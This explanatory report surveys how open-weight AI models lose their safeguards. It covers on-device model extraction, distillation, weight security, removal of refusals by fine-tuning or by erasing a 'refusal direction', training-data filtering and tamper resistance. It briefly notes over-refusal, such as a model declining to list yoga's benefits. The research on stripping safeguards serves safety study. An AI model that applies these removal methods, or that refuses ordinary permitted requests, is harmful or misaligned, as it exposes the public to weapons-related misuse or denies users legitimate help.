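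A few models could affect many apps because app developers often buy them from the same suppliers. The most widely shared encrypted model was in 81 apps. Sun and colleagues also found 60 cases of different companies using the same licence, including one shared by 12 companies. Some of these companies had probably not paid.

Most of the extracted models did narrow jobs such as recognising faces, reading bank cards or checking that a live person was in front of the camera. A thief could use a stolen model without paying for a licence, or study it to learn how to fool it. These thefts are poor evidence about the misuse of general-purpose models, which can do far more, but they show how little protection developers gave to models that were valuable to them.

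Later studies have measured different things, so they don't show whether the 41% figure has improved. *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (2023) found that developers had obfuscated only about 11% of the models in iPhone apps. A tool called DeMistify could automatically extract models from apps and run 83% of them, according to *NeuroDeX* (2025). In their survey *SoK* (2026), Huang, Zheng and colleagues judged existing defences to be partial, although they also thought many published attacks rely on demanding assumptions.

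A person with access to a phone's models may also be able to change them. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) catalogued 1,137 model files and bundles from Apple's own software. In one model, which predicts a user's interactions, changing 16 bytes of the weights reversed the result on seven of eight test inputs and left the eighth tied.

### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, someone sends one model (the teacher) many questions and saves its replies. They then train a second model (the student) on the pairs of questions and replies. For each pair, the training software adjusts the student's weights to make the saved reply a little more probable. Companies often do this with their own models to produce smaller and cheaper versions.

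The student learns whatever the replies demonstrate, so thousands of good answers to programming questions will improve its programming but do little for its chemistry. It also gets less information than it could from the teacher's weights, because a service normally returns only the chosen tokens and not the scores of all the others. The student needs some knowledge of language before distillation starts, so a rival still has to pay for pre-training or start from an open-weight model.

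A student model trained on a teacher model's outputs may not inherit the teacher's safeguards. Filters and account checks stay with the teacher's developer. The student can learn to refuse harmful requests by imitating the teacher's refusals, but whoever assembles the training data can leave those out. The student may then become nearly as helpful as the teacher on the subjects the data covers without learning when to refuse.

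Filters on the teacher model can still limit what the student model learns. If a service blocks questions about breaking into computers, the answers never reach the student's training set, and its developer must find that material elsewhere.

The OECD records that in 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese firms of breaching its terms by using large networks of accounts to extract Claude's abilities. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of training its open-weight model Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Both accusers have a stake, since Anthropic competes with these firms and the US government restricts their access to advanced chips.

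Tests of Kimi K3 offer some indirect evidence of distillation. British and American government institutes found that it was far worse than the leading US models at attacking software, and that it helped with such attacks without objecting. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain the gap, because Kimi K3 does much better on general tests and Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. A data set collected from Claude would therefore contain few good examples of hacking.

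This fits the accusation but is only weak evidence for it. Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking, and GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, did worse on the same tests. The lack of refusals is equally ambiguous, because a company can neglect refusal training whether or not it has copied anyone. Records showing who sent which questions to Claude, and when, would be much stronger evidence than test scores.

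### How well developers guard their weights

A developer that does not release its model must still protect it from theft. In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, published a scale that matches defences to attackers. They identified 38 routes of attack and estimated how feasible each would be for different attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, one co-author's security firm.

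The scale has five security levels. A developer at level 1 can keep out amateurs at most. Level 3 is meant to stop organised cybercriminals and insiders, who already have some access. A developer at level 5 could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by the world's most capable states.

Developers do not publicly state which security level they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk on the FAR.AI website about protecting data centres and weights. The highest, level 5, seems to be some years away. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists 43 measures and is intended to make level 5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff because companies must plan these years ahead.

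Even level 5 security would protect a model only where the developer applied it. If the developer gave a copy to a customer with level 1 security, a thief would likely target the customer instead. The miqu leak came from a customer's employee, so Mistral's own defences made no difference.

Thieves may also want the know-how behind a model. This is harder to guard than a single file, because an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. But a rival with only the know-how would still have to train a model, while stolen weights are ready to run.

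### Selling or restricting a model without publishing it

Limiting the number of recipients helps only if the number is small. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak is about 18% with 20 customers (1 − 0.99^20) and about 95% with 300 approved researchers. The 1% is only an illustration, but a developer planning to give copies to hundreds of people should probably test the model as if it were going to be public.

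A leak can also be worse than a planned release. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that LLaMA had ended up in "the worst place of all", because the general public still largely lacked access while anyone with bad intentions could get the model. A company that plans a release can finish its safety testing and refusal training first.

The senators asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use LLaMA through a service or in a restricted environment that Meta controlled. Either would have made a leak less likely, but would also have limited researchers who needed to alter the model freely.

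App developers can similarly keep a model on a server and have the app send it requests. *LM-Scout* (2025) found that 127 of 181 Android apps using language models did not properly prevent outsiders from reaching those models. An outsider who gets in can run up the developer's bill but does not obtain the weights, and the developer can fix the flaw once they notice it.

Companies that sell access to a hosted model are better placed to prevent copying than those that hand out copies, but a rival could still use any answer they sell to train its own model. The companies can limit how much each account uses, look for groups of accounts that act together, and block the most dangerous subjects. These measures make distillation slower and more expensive, and may keep some abilities out of the resulting model. They cannot prevent distillation altogether, because the answers that are useful to paying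 customers are also useful for training a rival's model.

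## Why do a model's built-in refusals come off so easily?

People who have a copy of a model can easily remove its refusals because refusal training mostly changes how the model responds to harmful requests. It leaves nearly all of the model's knowledge in place, so removing the refusals doesn't require teaching the model anything new.

### What a model knows and what it will say

Refusal training makes a model much more likely to give a reply such as "I can't help with that" when a request looks harmful. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison can usually still answer an exam question on the same chemistry.

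Researchers can measure a model's knowledge separately from its refusals. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. They counted whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model rated most probable as its first token as its answer, so even a model that would have refused in writing got a score. Removing the refusals barely changed these scores, so the refusals had hidden the knowledge without reducing it.

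A model stripped of its refusals may still detect that a request is harmful. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety in many languages, summarises work by Zhao and colleagues, who found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal inside models. The harmfulness signal can remain when someone suppresses the refusal signal. Anthropic published what looks like an example after stripping GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, for a test. Wright's *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China* (2026) reports that when a user asked for help to "kill people", the model's written reasoning went through several ethical objections, but the model then helped anyway.

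### Training that stops at the first few words

Developers add refusals late in training, using far less text than pre-training does. Removing refusals takes much less work than adding them. Safety training uses thousands or millions of examples, but Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) undid most of it with 100 or fewer. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, they concluded that safety training makes only "relatively surface-level changes".

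Safety training can make a model look safe by teaching it little more than how to begin its replies. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues sent 330 harmful requests to a small Llama 2 chat model, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then tested the version of the model that had no safety training. When they made its replies start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. In a similar test on Google's Gemma, the share fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. People who begin a sentence with an apology and a refusal seldom go on to give the instructions, and a model learns this pattern from ordinary text.

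To check whether real safety training had taken this shortcut, the researchers went through harmful answers token by token and compared the trained model's predictions with those of the untrained one. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

D = Σ p(w) × ln( p(w) / q(w) )

where p(w) is the probability that the trained model gives to a token w, q(w) is the probability from the untrained model, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. D is zero if the two models agree exactly. Suppose, for simplicity, that a reply can begin in only two ways, with a refusal or with an answer, and that training raises the probability of a refusal from 5% to 95%. Then D is 0.95 × ln(19) − 0.05 × ln(19), or about 2.65. In both the Llama and the Gemma models, D was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. Once a reply had got past its opening without a refusal, the safety-trained model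 behaved much like the untrained one.

The usual training methods do little to teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example replies either refuse from the start or answer the question, and they almost never write half of a harmful answer and then break off. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, software scores the model's own replies. If these nearly always open with a refusal, the model rarely produces harmful text for the software to penalise.

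Fine-tuning can undo the refusals quickly because it has little to change. When Qi and colleagues trained a Llama model on harmful examples, its predictions shifted most at the first few tokens of an answer. Six small updates to the weights raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

These were small models from 2023 and 2024. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes safety training in current models as shallow, but it cites the 2024 study for this, so it adds little evidence about newer models. Researchers have tried to train deeper refusals that resist removal, with mixed results.

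### One direction among thousands

Refusals are concentrated inside the model as well as in its replies. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and have found that some concepts correspond to directions in that space. Moving the point along one of these directions strengthens or weakens the concept.

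In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction of this kind for refusal in all 13 of the open-weight chat models they studied, which had up to 72 billion weights. When they erased it, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. When they strengthened it, the models refused harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous without proper guidance. This second result suggests that the direction controls refusal, because erasing it might have stopped refusals just by damaging the model.

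Arditi and colleagues noted that the direction they found might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal, and that larger or newer models might differ. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because a task is beyond the model, and found that each kind had its own direction. The researchers explain this as a shared core plus parts specific to each category. Some refusal remained after they removed a single direction.

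Refusal still seems to depend on a small part of a model's internal activity, though not on a single switch. Newer models have not become reliably harder to strip of their refusals. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared recent open-weight models with their predecessors. The newer Olmo model kept much more of its refusal under one removal method, while the newer Mistral Small kept no more than the old one. No newer model in the main pairs held up better than its predecessor against every method.

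### From $200 to ten minutes

The first careful measurements of what it costs to remove a model's refusals date from 2023. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service, for less than $0.20. The share of harmful requests it answered in full rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. With the same number of examples, the share for a small Llama 2 model rose from 0.3% to 50%.

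*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023), which describes the $200 experiment, came out the same month. Llama 2-Chat 70B was the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it, and Meta had invested heavily in its safety training. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the altered version refused five. The researchers kept their altered weights private.

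*Badllama 3* (2024) estimated that removing a model's refusals took hundreds of hours of computing in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. Arditi and colleagues put the cost at under $5 for a model with 70 billion weights.

By 2026 the work no longer required much skill either. In May the Financial Times, working with the safety group Alice, removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused, according to the newspaper's report, reprinted in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The reporters used a free program that automates the process. The program's author said that people had made more than 3,500 altered models with it, that these had been downloaded 13 million times, and that Google's Gemma 4 had lost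 its safeguards within 90 minutes of release. Google replied that this was a known problem "facing all open models". The test shows how easily a newspaper could get a model to answer, but it is much weaker evidence of danger, because an answer about a weapon may be wrong or no better than what a library holds.

Larger models cost more to strip. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion weights, at about $1,200. Wright reports that Anthropic's stripped copy scored 3%, 2% and 12% on three tests of refusal, compared with about 90% on each for the original. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, but academic groups found similar results on other models.

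A price of $1,200 would put off many curious individuals, but only one person has to pay it. Within weeks of GLM-5.3's release, a Palo Alto start-up was offering a version with many of the safeguards removed and advertising AI that "doesn't say no", Wright (2026) reported in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. Hugging Face now lists over 6,000 models labelled "abliterated", up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

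### The gap widens as models grow

If refusals hide knowledge, removing them should have a larger effect in a model that knows more. Dombrowski and colleagues tested this on five Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. They compared each original with copies whose refusals they had removed by fine-tuning or by erasing the refusal direction.

They wanted to know how often a model would give a correct and useful answer to a dangerous question. Measuring that directly would require a set of dangerous questions with expert answers, which would itself be hazardous to publish. So they multiplied two safer measurements:

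effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions the model gets right about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Compliance is the share of 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons that the model answers instead of refusing, as judged by another AI model. The "safety gap" is the stripped model's result minus the original's.

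Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous questions, while the versions stripped of their refusals complied with up to 95%. The original 70-billion-weight model was the exception, complying more often than the other originals. Accuracy rose from about 55% in the smallest model to about 85% in the largest, with or without refusals. Multiplying accuracy by a compliance rate of 95% would give the smallest model a score of about 0.52 and the largest about 0.81. The original models mostly scored below 0.05 at every size, so the gap between the original and stripped versions grew with model size.

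The formula probably understates the growth, because random guessing among four choices already gets 25% right. If we count only the part of the score above guessing, the smallest model is 40% of the way from chance to a perfect score and the largest is 80%. The largest model then scores about twice as high as the smallest, and the stripped results become 0.38 and 0.76.

Another weakness of the product is that it assumes a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones. Answering multiple-choice biology questions is also very different from doing laboratory work. The researchers lacked the hardware to handle the largest model the same way as the others, so they fine-tuned a compressed version and could not try the other method on it. They saw the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, but both families are old by now, and neither had safeguards designed to resist removal.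 The direction of the result is still easy to believe, because it requires only that bigger models know more and that their refusals can be removed about as completely as those of small ones. A developer who tests a model only with its refusals in place will see almost none of this growth.

### What removal costs in ability

Removing a model's refusals can make it worse at ordinary tasks, by an amount that depends on the method. When Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals by fine-tuning, a judge model typically rated the answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points lower than before, with smaller losses in larger models. Erasing the refusal direction instead had almost no effect on quality.

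Arditi and colleagues likewise found that removing refusals did little damage. For the largest model in each family they tested, scores on a broad test of knowledge changed by at most 1.4 points. Scores on a test of truthfulness all fell, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. That test covers conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse, so a drop is not surprising.

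Models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer may lose more ability when their refusals are removed. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested four such models on difficult but harmless problems, and most results were 5–30% worse after removal. A model that had solved 60% of the problems would solve 42–57% of them afterwards. But Anthropic found no significant loss of ability in its stripped copy of GLM-5.3, a newer and much larger model. A skilled team can probably keep nearly all of a model's ability, but someone who downloads a stranger's stripped copy can't be sure that its maker did.

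### Losing refusals by accident

Companies often fine-tune a model to make it better at their own work, without considering its refusals. In 2023, Qi and colleagues tested the effect of this by training models for one pass through widely used collections of ordinary requests and helpful replies, then sending the models harmful requests.

| Model | Training material | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
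|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | First set of ordinary requests | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Second set of ordinary requests | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | First set of ordinary requests | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | Second set of ordinary requests | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | Questions about images | 0% | 18.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals less than deliberate removal does, but the company doing it may not notice the damage. Qi and colleagues imagine a school that fine-tunes a model to tutor teenagers and assumes the original developer's safety training has survived. In their tests, refusals on malicious software, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others.

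Researchers suggest two reasons why further training can weaken a model's refusals. The model may partly forget earlier training when it learns something new, and training for helpfulness may conflict with training for harmlessness. The later finding about opening words suggests how this could happen. Responses in ordinary training examples nearly always begin by doing what the user asked, so training on them makes helpful openings more likely, perhaps even when the request is harmful.

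A company can preserve more of a model's refusals by mixing examples of them into its own training data. In one test, this reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 31.8% to about 20%, still well above the original 5.5%.

### The case for removing refusals

Some people remove refusals from models openly and on principle. The programmer who wrote the tool that the Financial Times used told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate. The programmer sees a model as a tool for finding and processing information, much like a search engine, and expects criminals to use it as they use other tools. The programmer also warned that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will stay in power permanently.

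People complain that refusals block legitimate work, and users of the big chatbots report having innocent requests refused. People who defend computer systems need to know how attacks work, police may want to simulate a terrorist plot to prevent one, and a novelist may need a convincing murderer. A model refuses based on what a request looks like, and it usually can't check who is asking or why.

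Developers of closed models answer that they can relax refusals for people whose identity they know. OpenAI and Anthropic both give registered organisations access to their models with the strongest hacking skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its specialised security model more permissive in June 2026. This resolves much of the practical complaint for established security firms, but it helps less if you are an independent researcher with no organisation to register, or have a private medical question and would rather not give a name. It doesn't address the complaint about power, because the same few companies decide who qualifies.

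A better reply is that stripping out refusals is far too blunt for the purposes its defenders mention. A novelist who wants a darker villain gets a model that will also try to help with explosives, and if the novelist posts that copy, everyone else can get it too. The comparison with a search engine also fails, because a search engine finds pages that somebody has already written, while a model can write new malicious code, adapt a plan to the user's circumstances, answer follow-up questions and encourage the user. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher, told NPR that some stripped models respond to talk of building a bomb with bubbly enthusiasm, and worried about the effect on somebody with no other company.

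The word "censorship" fits some refusals better than others. When a model won't discuss a medical dose, a historical atrocity or a political argument, the user loses something valuable and the public gains little protection. It is reasonable to object to a handful of companies setting that rule for everyone. Refusing to help design a biological weapon is much easier to defend, because the harm would fall on people who had no say in the risk. Developers could partly address the objection by training models to refuse less often on ordinary subjects. That would give honest users less reason to look for a copy with the refusals removed, although it wouldn't stop people who want one to build weapons.

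## Does it help to keep dangerous material out of the training data?

People can easily remove a model's refusals because the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights. A developer can instead try to keep that knowledge out by deleting dangerous material from the training text before pre-training starts, which researchers call training-data filtering. Anyone with a copy of the model then has to supply the missing knowledge, because they can't unlock what the model never learned.

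Filtering resists tampering better than refusal training does, at least for specialised science. Estimates of how much better vary widely. In one experiment, a filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one after training on about 100,000 tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, while in another, filtering still had an effect after 305 million tokens.

### A filter in two stages

The 305 million figure comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project of the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers tried to remove "proxy" knowledge, meaning biology that is close to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself, instead of working with real weapons information. As examples of what to remove, they used 24,453 scientific papers that other researchers had collected for a test called WMDP-Bio.

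The first stage of the filter was a list of keywords. A language model searched 15,231 of the papers for scientific terms that seldom appear in ordinary text, and 6,178 terms remained after pruning. The filter flagged any document containing at least two of them. About 92% of the documents passed and needed no further check. In tests, the list caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but roughly half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

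The second stage was meant to keep the harmless half of the flagged documents. A small language model, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, scored each flagged document from 0 to 1, and the filter deleted those scoring above about 0.01. A public health notice about coughs and pathogens might contain words on the keyword list but pass this second check. Building and running both stages added 0.83% to the computing needed to train a model.

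O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on all the text. For the "strong filter" model, they deleted everything the keyword list flagged, which was about 8% of documents in the main part of training and 9% in a final stretch that was richer in science. For the "weak filter" model, they used the second stage to keep harmless documents in the final stretch, so they deleted only 5% there. The contract for all of the project's pre-training cost $476,000, far more than most university groups can afford but a small sum for a leading AI company.

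### What the filtered models knew

WMDP-Bio has four-option multiple-choice questions, and a model can do well on it without any knowledge of biology. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also made a second version that doesn't show the model the options together, but measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately. Random guessing scores 25% on either version.

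| Model | Biothreat questions, options shown | Biothreat questions, options hidden | Broad test of knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the options were hidden. With the options shown, they scored 9 or 10 points above guessing, about half the unfiltered model's 18-point lead. Some of that may reflect clues left in the questions after screening, but the models still had some knowledge of the material. Filtering hardly reduced their general abilities. The weak filter's higher average comes mostly from a single test, which involves predicting the last word of a passage.

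The unfiltered model was of modest ability and had little knowledge of the subject either, so the experiment removed only a modest amount. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size that Meta trained on far more text, scored 65% on the version with options shown.

### What it takes to put the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues then tested whether someone with a copy of a filtered model could restore the missing knowledge. They fine-tuned the filtered models on the proxy papers for 10,000 steps, each a small update to the weights, and the models still showed substantial resistance. They report that people could undo earlier safeguards, which developers had added after pre-training, within several hundred steps or fewer.

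Fine-tuning the filtered models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats did not change their biothreat scores. This is an advantage over refusals, which ordinary fine-tuning can weaken.

The researchers also tried to go beyond filtering by teaching the models wrong answers. They had another model rewrite the papers with false biology and added these versions to the training text. The attempt failed, and often raised the filtered models' biothreat scores. The researchers suspect that the false papers still made the models familiar enough with the subject to spot clues in the questions.

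Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with earlier safeguards, but it is not much of an obstacle because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect the text to be harder to get than the computing power. The WMDP data sets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material would need rarer expertise. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing this filter would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already has suitable text.

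Filtering therefore protects a model mainly because anyone who wants to train it on the missing material must first collect and judge that material. This should stop curious users and many criminals, but not a group with trained biologists, which could then share the retrained model.

### Giving the model the missing text

Someone with a copy of a filtered model may not need to retrain it to get around the filtering. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper, and tested models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. A search tool that fetches papers from the web would give them the same kind of information.

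Adding circuit breaking helped. This is extra training that scrambles a model's internal activations when it processes text on a chosen subject. Filtered models with circuit breaking could not answer the questions properly even when given the abstract. But the defence failed when the researchers fine-tuned these models first and then supplied the abstract, and no defence they tested withstood that combination.

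O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the material, a person can find it too, so the model adds little. This argument is good when applied to finding facts but weaker when applied to using them. Someone without training may be able to download a virology paper and still need help to understand it, notice what it leaves out and adapt it. The experiment can't show how much a filtered model would help with those tasks, because the researchers designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had read the abstract.

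The weakness probably matters more for current models, which routinely search the web and work through long documents, than for the small ones in the experiment. In a post on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien, lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution. O'Brien argued that aggressive filtering might work for a time but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

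### Why other filters have done worse

Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's filtering of the training text for gpt-oss was ineffective. They suggest that success may depend on how developers filter the text. They add that comparisons are difficult because developers often don't publish how much they removed.

One plausible explanation is that OpenAI removed too little. It left about half of several biology-related data sets in place, while the keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of its targets in tests. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) deliberately mislabelled some of the text and found that even a small increase in the error rate made an accurate filter much less effective. A model as large as gpt-oss-120b, trained on trillions of tokens, could learn a lot from the half that remained. This explanation fits the reported failure,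 but the evidence doesn't prove it.

The breadth of the filter may matter too. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing a whole field of science gives lasting protection, while removing a niche topic does not. Their example of a niche topic comes from models trained on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary language. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of this kind, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that fine-tuning could in some cases restore the excluded knowledge quickly, and that a filtered model may already contain useful signals about it. This is plausible because viruses share much of their biology with the organisms that stay in the training data.

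Maiwald and colleagues got a more mixed result with protein models of up to 3 billion weights. Removing all viral proteins and their close relatives from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. Retraining on the removed proteins restored the ability for under $80, even in the largest model. But when the researchers removed only some families of virus, the models got worse mainly at those families. This suggests that a model needs data from a family to do well on it, which is hard to reconcile with the Scale Labs finding. The two groups studied different models, and the disagreement is unresolved. If Maiwald and colleagues are right, restricting access to the most dangerous sequence data would help, because someone with a copy of the model couldn't easily restore the ability without that data.

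The tests also differ. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents amounting to 20% of the training text for a model with 1 billion weights. They measured how well the model predicted the words of medical papers. After fine-tuning on 100,000 tokens of such papers, about the length of a novel, it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model did. O'Brien and colleagues used about 3,000 times as much text in their attack.

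I would not read these as two measurements of the same thing.

The prediction score improves as soon as a model learns the vocabulary and style of medical papers, whereas the questions in *Deep Ignorance* require particular facts. The model was also much smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*. Glarou and Jaggi raised the amount of text needed about 20-fold, to 2.09 million tokens, by pausing pre-training every 50 steps to make the model less likely to predict some of the removed medical text.

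### Does filtering work in larger models?

Experiments in 2026 mostly found that filtering had a bigger effect as models grew, even though a larger model learns more from each document and so might be expected to need a stricter filter.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and tried to keep medical knowledge out of them, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared deleting whole documents with deleting only the medical words and phrases. The second method can keep an article on growing vegetables while removing its one sentence about salmonella. They calculated that an unfiltered model could match their largest filtered model at predicting medical text with about one thirtieth of the computing if they had deleted documents, and less than one seven-thousandth if they had deleted words and phrases. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models.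 The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. As the models grew, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the rest. Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend in protein models, and explain that unfiltered models improve with size much faster than filtered ones on the removed material.

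These models are still small. gpt-oss-120b is about 17 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and GLM-5.3 is even larger. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses, or from a few that a search tool supplies. They also found that larger models needed less retraining, as a share of their original training, to recover. But Maiwald and colleagues found that this share rose with size in protein models, so the evidence is less consistent on durability than on the initial effect.

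### Science, toxic language and hacking

Filtering works best for specialised science. A model can learn the precise facts involved only from a small part of the training text, so removing that part leaves a real gap in its knowledge.

Filtering does much worse with toxic language and willingness to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested a model with 1.7 billion weights whose makers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of its training data. The model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than an unfiltered version, and it was considerably easier to mislead with a prompt full of examples in which an assistant complied. The researchers suspect that filtering can block knowledge but not tendencies, because a tendency needs no precise information. For example, a model that has never read an insult can still form one from ordinary words. The *International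 AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction between broad fields of knowledge and narrower behaviours.

Some researchers have argued that a model needs to see bad material in order to recognise and refuse it. Rathi and Radford found that this need not hold for knowledge. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model whose training data had only medical words and phrases removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the ordinary ones. They think this is because it only had to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. Toxic sentences use familiar words, so a model can't identify them that way. The model whose training data had whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

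Much fraud probably belongs with toxic language here, because it mostly requires fluent, persuasive writing, which no developer would want to remove.

It is harder to judge whether filtering would limit a model's hacking ability. Hacking requires specialised knowledge, as biology does, but attackers and defenders need nearly the same knowledge, because both have to read code closely and find its flaws. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones. A model trained without any guides to breaking into computers could still program well and work out much of what the guides contain. Roland and colleagues removed cybersecurity research papers, along with material on other subjects, but left general programming code in. They measured how well the model predicted such papers, which is weak evidence about whether it could attack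 a real system.

Biology has some of this overlap too, since knowledge used to make vaccines is also relevant to weapons. A thoroughly filtered model will be less useful to some of the doctors and virologists who have good reasons to run a model on their own machines. Roland and colleagues partly address this by training small add-on modules for sensitive subjects alongside the main model. Removing a module removes most of the model's knowledge of that subject. One training run can then produce several versions, at a fifth of the cost of training five filtered models separately. A developer could publish the version without the modules and offer the full one to vetted users through its own service.

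### Which developers say they filter

Several developers of open-weight models report some filtering, including OpenAI for gpt-oss. Maiwald and colleagues also cite Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI helped to write, call filtering one of the most durable defences currently available. This recommendation is weaker evidence of Z.AI's own practice than an account of what it removed from the training data of a particular GLM model. Among developers of closed models, Anthropic has experimented with removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before training.

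Developers' reports of filtering give little information about how well a model is protected. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the leading developers who mentioned filtering explained precisely what they had removed, how much, by what method, or how they had checked the result. An outsider therefore can't tell a filter that catches 98% of the relevant documents from one that leaves half of them in. Publishing the amounts would take a developer almost no effort. Showing that the filter worked takes more work because it means training a second model without the filter, although comparing a pair of small models would give at least a rough answer.

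## Can a model be trained to resist modification?

Filtering has to happen before pre-training, so it cannot protect a model that already exists. Researchers have looked for ways to train a finished model so that later fine-tuning cannot easily undo its safeguards. These methods can make tampering harder, but independent testers have repeatedly defeated them with much less effort than their inventors reported. The most resistant models have also lost a good deal of ordinary ability.

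### Resistance as a price

Tamper resistance is the amount of effort someone with a copy of the model must spend before a safeguard fails. Researchers usually measure it in fine-tuning steps, each of which updates the model's weights once using a small batch of examples. Some instead count examples, hours of computing or money.

A claim that a model "resists 500 steps" of training means little without the batch size, the model's size and the kind of training. With batches of 64 examples, 500 steps process 32,000 examples, while with batches of four they process only 2,000. Each step also takes more computation on a larger model.

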